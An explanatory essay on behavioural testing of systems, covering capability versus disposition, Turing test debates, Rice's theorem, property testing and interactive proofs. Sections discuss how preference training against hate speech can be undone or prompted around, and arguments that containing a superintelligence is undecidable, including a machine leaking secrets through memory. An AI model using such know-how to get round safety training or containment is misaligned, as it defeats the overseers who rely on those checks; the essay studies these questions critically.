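# Behavioural testing: how a system's outputs can show what it is able to do

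## What is a behavioural test, and what is a capability?

In a behavioural test, a tester gives a system inputs, observes its outputs and draws a conclusion about what the system can do, without using any knowledge of how it works inside. Engineers call this a black-box test. School examinations, driving tests and many of the tests that companies and governments now run on AI systems work this way. Computer scientists have worked out what a tester can and cannot establish from inputs and outputs alone, statisticians have worked out how strongly a sample of results supports a conclusion, and philosophers have argued since 1950 about whether good answers could show that a machine thinks.

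### A sealed device that multiplies

Suppose a sealed box has a keypad and a small display, and its seller claims that it multiplies. A tester may only type in two whole numbers and read the result. She may not open the box or look at a wiring diagram. She types 23 and 34, and the display shows 782, which is right.

The numbers she types are the inputs, the figures on the display are the outputs, and whatever happens in between is the mechanism. The display would show 782 whether the mechanism did long multiplication, added 23 to itself repeatedly, or looked up the answer in a table of products worked out beforehand.

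Suppose the keypad takes whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. That makes 100 million ordered pairs, and the tester can try only a few, so she needs a rule for choosing them. The task distribution is the set of possible tasks together with the probability that each one comes up in the test. It affects which faults she finds. Suppose the box goes wrong whenever both numbers are 1,000 or more. If every pair is equally likely to come up, 81 per cent of her draws will hit the fault, and she will find it almost at once. If she draws only the sums a greengrocer does, multiplying a price in pence by a handful of items, she will never see the fault, and a greengrocer using the box won't either. The claim that the box can multiply is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which multiplications it covers.

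A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, also has to judge the answers. Multiplication is easy to grade because there is one right answer and a second calculator can supply it. Even so, a grader that checks only the last digit will pass a box that gets only the last digit right.

In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) give an engineering reason for testing a system without looking inside it. A tester who does not know the implementation cannot be biased by it, and concentrates on inputs that represent the whole range. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also define skill only in terms of inputs and outputs. For each possible input, the possible outputs are ranked by how well they serve the goal, and a system is skilled if, across all inputs, it picks the top-ranked outputs often enough to meet some threshold. They accept that a complete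 table of answers would be perfectly skilled by this definition.

Few people object to saying that a pocket calculator multiplies, but saying that it thinks is more contentious. In Hauser and Rapaport's *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005), Rapaport answers Hauser's question in the title of his comments, saying that mere calculating isn't thinking. A tester can check a calculator's multiplication against a second calculator, but has no comparable way to check whether it thinks.

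### Turing's proposal

The mathematician Alan Turing offered a way round this in 1950. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts, and asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in what he called the imitation game.

In Turing's game, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a person and a machine, and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the person. The machine tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the person tries to help. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning. The test itself sets no time limit or pass mark, so a failed forecast would not make it a bad test.

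In a chapter for *The Turing Test Sourcebook*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad calls Turing's change of question an equivocation, because Turing starts from whether machines can think and goes on to consider whether they can do what thinkers like us can do. The substitution appealed to anyone who wanted a test because doing is observable, while thinking is an internal state. In Turing's test, as with the sealed box, questions go in and answers come out, but the interrogator both picks the tasks and grades the answers. Turing largely left the choice of questions to the interrogator, so the task distribution is whatever interrogators happen to think of.

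On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Turing held that if something can carry on a conversation with us, we have good grounds to think it has intelligence like ours. He did not claim, as some of his critics have supposed, that only such a thing could be intelligent. He meant success in the game to be sufficient evidence of intelligence, but thought failure would show very little. The encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie, and so loses when the interrogator asks whether it is a machine. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) disputes that success is sufficient, objecting that a machine could pass by looking up stored replies.

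### What a system can do and what it does

The honest machine might be able to keep up a pretence of being human, even though it doesn't try to. So a tester needs to distinguish a system's dispositions, which are what it tends to do, from its capabilities, which are what it would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if it were directed at the task.

Block came to this distinction while trying to put Turing's idea in its best possible form, as Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000) describe in *Turing Test: 50 Years Later*. He first defined conversational intelligence as the disposition to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, so that a machine could not qualify merely because its interrogator had asked poor questions. He then changed "disposition" to "capacity", because a system can have a capacity without the matching disposition when certain internal conditions are not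 met. For example, a multiplying box with its child lock on is disposed to show only zeros, whatever one types, but it still has the capacity to multiply.

Not everyone separates abilities from dispositions. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) treat abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning tendencies to succeed that can show up in more than one way. The choice of words makes little difference to a tester, because on either usage, what a system does when left alone is poor evidence of what it could do.

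In 1965, Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction in linguistics between competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the usual definitions: competence is the internal knowledge underlying a capacity, and performance is the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. Someone who gets a sum wrong because she misread bad printing has performed badly, but she is still as competent at arithmetic as before.

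Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. Some learning systems come close to human accuracy yet fail in strange ways that no human would, and he asked how anyone could know whether such failures reflect a deep difference in underlying capacities or only something superficial. Giving two systems the same test under the same conditions can be unfair, because the conditions may hamper one more than the other. If two boxes both multiply but one has a 7 key that sticks, an identical typed test will rank that box lower because of its key. Bias can also come from the human side of the comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* points out that critics have judged machine performance very sceptically but have given little scrutiny to how they select and score the human equivalent, so machines are measured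 against an inflated idea of what people can do.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapted the long literature on human abilities to AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Their main case is large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

Harding and Sharadin begin with a naive procedure: give the model one task under one set of conditions, and credit it with the capability if it succeeds. But the model may succeed by luck or fail because of the conditions. To illustrate luck, they imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every next piece of text at random, and so has some chance of matching any answer a real model gives. An obvious fix is to say that a model can do a task if there are some conditions under which it does the task reliably. Harding and Sharadin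 suspect that most people in machine learning work with this idea, but they think it is still wrong, because a system can succeed reliably while doing something else.

Their example is a man named Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all these vases before, with their labels. Or he may be separating well-kept vases from battered ones, and in this collection the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. In either case, he cannot detect forgeries, even though he sorted these vases correctly.

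So they add a conditional. A model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries for that task: if being directed at the task best explains the model's output, then the model succeeds. They call the if-clause "trying" for short, whether or not it really is trying.

**Background conditions.** Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its mathematical core, a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. The background conditions are everything that turns this function into something a person can type at: the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, any hidden instructions from the developer, the content filters, and the wording of the prompt. They admit that the boundary between the model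 and these conditions is largely a convention. For addition, the pair 23 and 34 is a query, which a tester has to turn into an input such as "What is 23 + 34?", and there are endless ways to do so. A clumsy prompt doesn't remove a capability, because the definition requires only that *some* set of conditions will do. Elicitation means finding better conditions.

The model has to succeed **reliably**, meaning over a range of suitable queries. A single well-chosen example is weak evidence. Harding and Sharadin do not set a required percentage, and the threshold depends on what is at stake. When the task is producing hate speech, for example, one may worry if the model does it in any situation at all.

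One proposed test of whether a model **tries** to do a task uses only inputs and outputs. The model's output counts as directed at the task if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when she changes something that doesn't. Suppose the prompt is "What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay at 57 when she asks instead for the sum of 23 and 34.

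Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 34 + 23. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it still outputs 57 when 23 is changed to 24, so it was not trying to add. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may also output 57, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" will probably change the output. Neither 57 is evidence that the model can add, and this is how the analysis excludes success by coincidence. It excludes irrelevant failure in the same way, since an output of 53 from the random-number prompt is not evidence that the model is bad at addition. A model can also try to add and fail. If it answers 58, changes its answer to 59 when 23 becomes 24, and still answers 58 when the original question is reworded, it is trying to add but getting the sum wrong.

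To test for a capability, the tester writes many queries, chooses several sets of conditions, collects the outputs, and discards those that fail a test for trying, set in advance. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. Discarding outputs can change a score considerably. Suppose a model receives 200 additions, answers 120 of them with the same polite refusal, and gets 76 of the other 80 right. It scores 38 per cent on the whole test and 95 per cent on the additions it attempted. Harding and Sharadin sensibly caution that the evidence gets weaker as more outputs are discarded, especially if the model tries only on a narrow range of queries.

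The analysis also distinguishes the effects of different interventions on a model. Putting a few solved examples before a question helps get the model to try the right task. Having it write out its reasoning step by step doesn't change whether it tries, but makes it more likely to succeed when it does. Developers also commonly train models further on human preferences between outputs, after which the models produce hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think that the models mostly keep the ability, because this training is slight compared with the earlier training, a little more training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get round it. In their terms, the model tries less often but would still succeed if it tried. If a content filter blocks every harmful output, the model and filter together lack the ability to produce such output, but the model itself keeps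 it, much as a person can still break vases in general when the one in front of her is wrapped in thick padding.

The analysis runs into difficulty when preference training works perfectly. A model that never tries to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt, seems no longer able to produce it. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the analysis implies that it has the ability. Philosophers raised the same counterexample to conditional accounts of human ability in the 1960s. One known repair requires that the agent have some action practically available that, if she tried it, would typically lead to her doing the task. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces the relevant text. They offer the repair only if it is needed, and they are unsure whether "if it tried, it would succeed"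 is definitely true or false of such a model, given how thin their notion of trying is.

The repair brings disposition back into the definition of capability, because how probable a text is depends on what the model tends to do. It does so in the case where someone testing for dangerous capabilities would most like to keep capability and disposition separate.

### From outputs to a capability

A behavioural test gives the tester only a list of inputs and outputs. From that list, she can conclude that the system has a capability by deduction, by generalising from a sample, or by inference to the best explanation. These methods differ in what they require and in how much they can establish.

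A tester can sometimes deduce with certainty that a system has a capability. If the box accepts only single digits, there are 100 possible pairs. If she tries them all, finds every answer right, and assumes that the box will always answer the same question in the same way, it follows that the box multiplies single digits. Testing every pair of numbers up to 9,999 would take her a little over three years at one pair a second, nonstop. Conversation has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Many philosophers have nevertheless read the Turing test as deductive, so that it would be logically impossible for an unintelligent thing to pass. Block's machine with its stored replies is the standard counterexample to that reading.

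James Moor proposed a weaker reading in *An analysis of the turing test* (1976). He treated the imitation game as a way to collect inductive evidence. If a machine does well over a wide sample of conversation, we have reason to believe that it thinks, though we may withdraw that belief if later evidence counts against it. Saygin and colleagues report that Moor thought the format was good for two reasons. An interrogator can use conversation to test, directly or indirectly, virtually every activity that we would count as evidence of thinking. The test is also severe, because skill at one activity, however complex, is not enough for a machine to do well.

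Moor also answered critics who wanted to look inside the machine before concluding that it thinks. He argued that evidence about its internal workings *might alter* a justified conclusion that it thinks, but that this does not make such evidence *necessary to reach* the conclusion. He thought the critics had never shown that it was necessary. In a later paper, he gave the example of a machine that passes the test but is then found to have been operated remotely by a human, which would be a reason to reassess the conclusion.

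*A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects that one claimed advantage of the inductive reading is not unique to it. Moor noted that on his reading we need not call a machine with a giant table of replies intelligent, but the same is true of any reading on which passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects instead that Moor seems to treat a rigorous Turing test as a single event that the machine passes or fails. A machine could pass one run by luck, even a fairly long one with fairly expert participants, but repeated long runs with different experts can make the chance of a lucky pass as small as one wishes. This point helps Moor's position more than it hurts it, because an inductive argument should get stronger with a larger sample.

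A tester can generalise from the questions she asked to other questions of the same sort, which supports the prediction that the machine will go on giving good answers. But the claim that the machine *thinks* is about how it produces those answers, and she cannot establish that by generalising from the answers, however many she collects.

Douglas Stalker made roughly this point in his 1978 reply. According to Saygin and colleagues, he said that Moor's reading was explanatory rather than inductive, and that Moor was using thought to explain the machine's success without having shown that this was the *best* explanation. Stalker offered another explanation, which referred to the computer's physical structure, its program and its physical environment but used no mental concepts. He allowed that explanations by thought may suit people, but he held that computers are fundamentally different and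 preferred the mechanical explanation for them.

In the same year, Moor replied that the two explanations need not compete. One can explain what a computer does in terms of physics, circuits, programs or abstract automata without these explanations contradicting each other. An explanation in terms of thinking may even be preferable, because it is simpler and easier to follow than one that traces millions of changes in circuit states.

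Moor seems right that the box can be said to multiply even though currents flow inside it. But his answer covers only explanations at different levels, and the competing explanations that most trouble a tester are at the same level. "It works out the product" and "it retrieves a product that somebody stored" cannot both be true of the same answer. To choose between them, the tester needs an input for which they predict different outputs. Harding and Sharadin changed the prompt in this way to distinguish adding from obeying an instruction to output 57. If the box has stored only the products of numbers below 1,000, asking it for 2,000 times 3,000 will reveal this. Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. If the box has stored all 100 million products, the tester cannot determine from its display which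 explanation is true.

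## What is the difference between deciding a property and testing for it?

The tester can establish that the sealed box multiplies, even if she never learns how, because its keypad allows only 100 million questions and she can try them all. But if the seller claims that the box multiplies whole numbers of any length, there are infinitely many questions. She might then ask to open the box and read its program, hoping to find out whether the claim is true.

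To *decide* a property is to give the right yes-or-no answer about it for every system in some class, always in finite time. To *test for* a property is to gather limited evidence about it, with a stated chance of error. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can decide a great many properties, though the answer for a particular system might still be settled. They have also proved that testing sometimes takes surprisingly little evidence.

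### Rice's theorem

Some programs never finish, such as one that searches for an even prime greater than 2 and stops only when it finds one. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop, or halt. If such a procedure existed, we could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and determines whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. Given its own text, Contrary would halt if and only if it didn't halt. This is a contradiction, so no such procedure can exist.

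In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to almost everything else that a program does. Every program computes a function, which is partial if the program runs for ever on some inputs and so gives no output for them. A property, in Rice's sense, depends only on the function, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Multiplying correctly is such a property, but being under 100 lines long isn't, because a long program and a short one can compute the same function. A property is trivial if every computable function has it or none does. Rice proved that a property of this kind is decidable if and only if it is trivial, as Fox (2024) states in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*.

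The proof shows that a procedure for deciding any such property would also solve the halting problem. For example, suppose a procedure called Judge could read any program and decide whether it multiplies correctly. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program N that takes two numbers, runs M on w, discards the result, and then multiplies the two numbers correctly.

If M halts on w, N gets past its first stage and multiplies correctly, if a little late. If M doesn't halt on w, N never outputs anything, so it doesn't multiply. Judge's verdict on N would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. Since anyone can write N for any M and w, Judge would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Nothing here depends on multiplication. For another property, one replaces the second stage of N with some program that has the property. (If a program that never outputs anything already has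 the property, one runs the argument on the absence of the property instead.)

Judge can read the full text of a program, while a behavioural tester has only a finite list of inputs and outputs. If no procedure can decide these properties from the text, none can decide them from the list.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program. As Fox points out, someone may still be able to establish the property for a particular program. For example, anyone who can follow ten lines of code for long multiplication can prove that the code works. The theorem also allows for a procedure that gives correct answers about many programs and reports "unknown" for the rest.

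People can sometimes settle individual cases of an undecidable problem, as they have with busy beavers. A Turing machine is a simplified model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. Among the machines with a given number of internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols behind. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) explains that no general procedure can identify busy beavers. At the time, the best machine known with five working states left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and people believed, but could not prove, that about 40 others would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs for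 more than 47,176,870 steps and then halts, though the general problem remains undecidable.

A tester can also escape the theorem by restricting the class of systems, but she has to choose the restriction carefully, because a limit on running time is not enough. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (Karper, 2013) describes a small language in which every program halts, because each loop runs once for every item in a list that the program has already built. The language can express addition, multiplication, exponentiation and a test for prime numbers, although no program in it can run all the others. The halting problem is trivial for this class, since the answer is always yes.

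Whether a program multiplies correctly remains undecidable even for fast programs that always finish. We can change N so that it runs M on w for only as many steps as the first number has digits. If M has halted by then, N outputs the product plus one, and otherwise it outputs the correct product. This new N is fast, always finishes, and could be written in Karper's language. It multiplies numbers of every length correctly if and only if M never halts on w, so a procedure that decided which fast programs multiply correctly would again solve the halting problem. If M halts after a trillion steps, for example, N is right whenever the first number has fewer than a trillion digits and wrong otherwise.

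The question is decidable if both the inputs and the running time are limited, because one can then try every input and wait for every answer. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, observes that exhaustive black-box testing is possible only for systems that are memoryless functions on finite domains. A language model, in Harding and Sharadin's narrow sense of the term, always produces the same scores for the same list of tokens, so it meets this condition if the length of its prompts is limited.

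But possible does not mean feasible. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the tester cares only about prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long, which is a short paragraph of English. There are 100,000 choices for each of 100 positions, so the number of prompts is

(10^5)^100 = 10^500.

If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have checked fewer than 10^116 by now. Current models accept prompts thousands of times longer than this.

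Reading the mechanism may be quicker than trying every prompt, but that isn't guaranteed either. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that nobody can verify a highly capable AI system, but grants that a safety property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though the computation is intractable in the worst case. The paper responds to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that the problem goes away if developers build only finite systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this helps with one system at a time, whereas a system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might turn into. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can supply such a guarantee in general. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a permanent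 certificate, but a tester who wants to know about one system as it is today doesn't need that guarantee, provided she can carry out the computation for that system.

Memory adds a further difficulty for someone who can't open the box. A box might multiply correctly a thousand times and then start to fail, so trying every pair of numbers once would not be enough. Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009), in *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality*, consider a questioner who exchanges messages with a hidden contestant and wants to know whether it is a finite-state machine, the sort of simple device that runs a lift. They prove that no deterministic questioner can establish this with certainty in a finite number of rounds. A more powerful device can imitate any finite-state machine, so the questioner can never be sure she is talking to one. She can't rule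 it out either, because somebody could have built a finite-state machine that stores exactly the replies she has received so far.

Extra computing power would not help her, because she lacks information about what the contestant would do next. The proof holds even if she has a magic device that solves the halting problem. Neumann and colleagues note that the question becomes decidable if she knows an upper limit on the number of states, but that limit is a fact about the mechanism, and she would have to get it from somewhere other than the conversation.

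### Is intelligence undecidable?

In a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues apply these theorems to superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They ask whether a procedure could decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people. They prove that none could, using the same kind of argument as the proof above. They define a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I, and then runs a routine that harms humans. The program does harm if and only if T halts on I, so a procedure that could decide whether programs do harm would solve the halting problem. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible. They also conclude, from Rice's theorem, that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, since displaying superintelligence is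 a non-trivial property.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusions go further than it supports. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable if some control strategy both stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A guard that blocks every program it cannot show to be safe lets no harm through, but it fails this definition because it will also block some harmless programs. The proof has no bearing on how useful such a guard could be.

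Alfonseca and colleagues consider the reply that one could restrict the class of programs, as engineers do when they formally verify train-scheduling software. They reject it because a superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express every computable function) and would take the state of the world as its input. The second reason has some force, but the first has very little, because the ten-line program for long multiplication is written in a Turing-complete language too. A language's expressive power is a fact about the class of all programs written in it, while someone wondering whether a superintelligence has arrived is asking about one machine.

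Fox objects on different grounds. He distinguishes a function from the machines that compute it, and calls any set of machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits. Any non-trivial trait that requires a machine to finish within some time limit is syntactic, because for every fast machine there is a slow one that computes the same function after running many pointless loops.

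Fox suspects that intelligence is a trait with a time limit. He thinks that if ChatGPT took a year to reply to each question, the delay would affect how intelligent we judged it to be, however impressive the replies. If he is right, Rice's theorem does not apply to intelligence, and it remains unproven whether intelligence is decidable. He makes a similar point about containment. He accepts that if harm depends only on a machine's outputs, then containment is a semantic trait and Alfonseca and colleagues are right that it is undecidable. But he would also require that a contained machine not leak dangerous information while it works, for instance by writing a secret into its memory and then erasing it. Two machines with identical outputs can differ in whether they leak such information.

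Fox is right about what Rice's theorem covers, but this gives little reason to hope that intelligence is decidable, and he doesn't claim that it does. He himself proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable. The fast version of N above gives another example, because multiplying numbers of every length correctly *and quickly* is an undecidable syntactic trait. The same argument applies to any definition of intelligence that demands good answers to inputs of every length, as long as some program meets the definition with a little time to spare. So adding a time limit to the definition takes intelligence outside Rice's theorem, but the halting problem may still make it undecidable unless the definition also limits the inputs.

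In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) includes both kinds of limit in his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and still claims undecidability. AGI is a loose term for AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and he proposes to make it exact. Under his definition, an agent counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a task distribution, a way of scoring, and a budget that limits its computing, memory, samples, time and use of tools. The agent must have breadth, which means reaching a certain score with at least a certain probability on a task drawn at random. It must also meet other requirements, such as learning new tasks and coping with small changes to them.

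Majumdar argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI soundly and completely, that is, output "yes" for every agent that qualifies and for no others. He reasons that Rice's theorem applies because whether an agent qualifies depends only on its behaviour, and some agents qualify while others don't.

Rice's theorem is about all programs, but Majumdar's certifier has to deal only with agents that keep to the budget. The proof fails under that restriction. N has to begin by running M on w, which may take forever, and an agent that runs forever exceeds the budget and is no longer in the class. If N instead gives up when the budget runs out, its behaviour depends only on what M does within the budget. The certifier can find that out by running M for the same length of time, and nothing about N now shows whether M would ever halt.

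Majumdar assumes a finite list of tasks in another of his theorems. Suppose the list is finite here too, that each task allows only finitely many courses of events, with known probabilities, and that the same holds for whatever else the definition mentions, such as the small changes to tasks. The certifier can then run the agent through every course of events in every task, work out the scores and check them against each requirement. It always finishes, because the budget limits every run. AGI as Majumdar defines it is therefore decidable, and his theorem does not hold under his own restriction. Undecidability could return if the budget grew with the size of the task, as it does for the fast version of N, but Majumdar's budget is a fixed set of limits. The certifier might need longer than the age of the universe, but that is the same difficulty as with the 10^500 prompts, and not a result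 of Rice's theorem.

Majumdar is more convincing when he says that generality is relative to a task distribution. If a general agent may fail on up to 5 per cent of tasks, an agent that fails at one task no longer qualifies once that task makes up 6 per cent of the distribution.

He also argues that no finite record of an agent's results can settle whether it qualifies, unless one restricts the possible task distributions. This is true only of borderline cases. However many tasks a tester decides to sample, she can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of exactly 5 per cent from some rate just above it. But a few dozen tasks are enough to expose an agent that fails on half of all tasks. Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the right answer at the border, and one branch of computer science starts by dropping that requirement.

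### Property testing

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron set out the general theory of property testing in 1998. Their tester is a randomised procedure that can ask for the value of an unknown function f at inputs of its choice. The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they differ. A function is ε-far from a property if one would have to change its value on at least a share ε of the inputs to give it the property. The tester must then do two things:

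- if f has the property, accept it with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is ε-far from the property, reject it with probability at least 2/3.

The tester may either accept or reject a function that lacks the property but comes close to having it. The figure of 2/3 is only a convention, because running the tester many times and taking the majority verdict can make the chance of error as small as one likes.

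If a tester can check the sealed box's answers against a second calculator, this is ordinary sampling. Property testing becomes more interesting when she has no correct answers to compare them with.

### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published the best-known example around 1990. In it, a function f takes a string of n bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs a single bit. Adding two strings means adding the bits in each position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 1011 + 0110 = 1101. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of strings x and y.

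Each linear function has a fixed set of positions, and it outputs 1 if the number of 1s in those positions is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, the function that uses the first and third positions outputs 0 for 1011, which has two 1s there, and 1 for 0110, which has one. Their sum, 1101, also has one 1 in those positions, so the output is 1, which equals 0 + 1 as required. There are 2^n linear functions on strings of n bits, one for each choice of positions.

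The tester wants to know whether an unknown f is one of these, but she doesn't know which one it would be. In each round she picks x and y at random, asks for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks that the first two add up to the third. She doesn't need to know any of the correct values, because she only checks the answers against one another.

A linear function passes every round. If f differs from every linear function on at least 10 per cent of inputs, it passes each round with a probability of at most 0.9. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld had a weaker bound, and this one comes from a later proof by Mihir Bellare and colleagues, which is short enough to give in outline. For each linear function, let c be the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. If the two functions differ on 10 per cent of inputs, c is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Fourier analysis on bit strings supplies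 two facts. The squares of all 2^n values of c add up to exactly 1, and the probability that f passes a round is

P(pass) = ½ + ½ × (the sum of the cubes of all the values of c).

Since f differs from every linear function on at least 10 per cent of inputs, no c is greater than 0.8. Each cube is c² times c, so it is at most 0.8 times c². The squares add up to 1, so the cubes add up to at most 0.8, and P(pass) is at most ½ + 0.4 = 0.9.

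The rounds are independent, so the probability that such an f passes all 30 is at most 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. This bound does not depend on the length of the strings, so 90 questions are enough whether the strings have 100 bits, which gives about 10^30 inputs, or 1,000 bits, which gives about 10^301.

A function can pass the test without being linear. Suppose f matches a linear function except on one input in a million. Each round checks three inputs, so 30 rounds have less than one chance in 10,000 of including a bad one, and f will almost certainly pass. The tester can therefore conclude only that f is probably *close* to linear, meaning that it differs from a linear function on a small fraction of inputs, with all inputs counted equally. This helps her little if the rare bad inputs are the ones that matter to her, and there can still be many of them, since one in a million of the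 10^500 prompts is 10^494 prompts.

A single failed round, in which f(x) + f(y) is not f(x + y), proves that f isn't linear. This asymmetry between failing and passing is the basis for the common claim that tests can only refute.

### Self-correction

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to deal with the remaining bad inputs, at least for functions of this sort. Suppose f is within 10 per cent of some linear function g, and the user wants g(x) for a particular x. She picks a random string r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and adds the two answers. She does this instead of asking for f(x) because f may be wrong on x, in which case it would be wrong every time she asked.

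If both answers are right, their sum is g(x + r) + g(r), which equals g(x) because g is linear and the two r's cancel. Whatever x is, each of the two strings is completely random on its own, so each answer has at most a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Their sum is therefore right at least 80 per cent of the time, *for every x*. If she repeats this 15 times with fresh random strings and takes the majority answer, she will be wrong less than half a per cent of the time, so she can use a program that is right about most inputs to get an answer that is very probably right for any input.

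The same idea works for the sealed box, if the user is content with the last four digits of each product. Suppose the box is wrong on 1 per cent of pairs, and she wants 23 × 34 but doesn't trust the box on that particular pair. She picks two random numbers, say 9,000 and 5,000, and splits each of her own numbers into a random part and a remainder. Working with the last four digits only, 23 is 9,000 + 1,023, because the sum is 10,023, and 34 is 5,000 + 5,034. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products:

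| Question to the box | Last four digits of the answer |
|---|---|
| 1,023 × 5,034 | 9782 |
| 1,023 × 5,000 | 5000 |
| 9,000 × 5,034 | 6000 |
| 9,000 × 5,000 | 0000 |

These add up to 20,782, whose last four digits are 0782, and 23 × 34 is 782. She has obtained the product without asking the box to multiply 23 by 34. Each of the four pairs is random when taken alone, so the chance that the box gets any of them wrong is at most 4 per cent. If she makes five such attempts and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

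Both methods assume that f stays the same throughout. A box that changed its answers in response to earlier questions could defeat them, and computer scientists devised interactive proofs partly to deal with such boxes. The methods also need an equation that links the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for random others. Multiplication, linear functions and many other functions in algebra have such equations, but nobody knows of one for recovering the answer to a legal question from the answers to four random ones. For tasks like that, the tester has to grade sampled answers one at a time. A good score is evidence that the system answers most questions of that kind correctly, but testing doesn't make the system any more reliable on the particular question a user asks.

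## How strong is the evidence from a limited number of tests?

In 1985 three computer scientists described a kind of test that gives testers strong evidence even from a system designed to mislead them.

### Interactive proofs

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) defines an interactive proof, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power. The verifier can do only modest calculations, but she can ask questions and toss coins in private. With very high probability, she must accept a true claim if the prover follows the agreed procedure, and reject a false claim whatever the prover does. She therefore doesn't need to trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as she trusts her own coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to a proof "explained in class",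 where listeners can ask about the difficult steps, rather than one written in a book.

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives the best-known example. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots can turn one into the other. Suppose two graphs each have four dots and three lines. In the first, the lines join the dots in a row, and in the second, they join one dot to each of the other three. These graphs aren't isomorphic, because only the second has a dot with three lines. With thousands of dots, such differences can be very hard to find, and nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly.

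Suppose the prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks graph A for heads or graph B for tails.
2. She shuffles the labels on its dots at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover replies "A" or "B".
4. She accepts the round if the reply matches her coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always work out which one she shuffled. In the small example, it only has to look for a dot with three lines. If the graphs are isomorphic, shuffling A produces the same graphs with the same probabilities as shuffling B, so the graph she sends contains no information about the coin and the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all k rounds is 1 in 2^k, or about 1 in 1,000 for 10 rounds and 1 in a million for 20.

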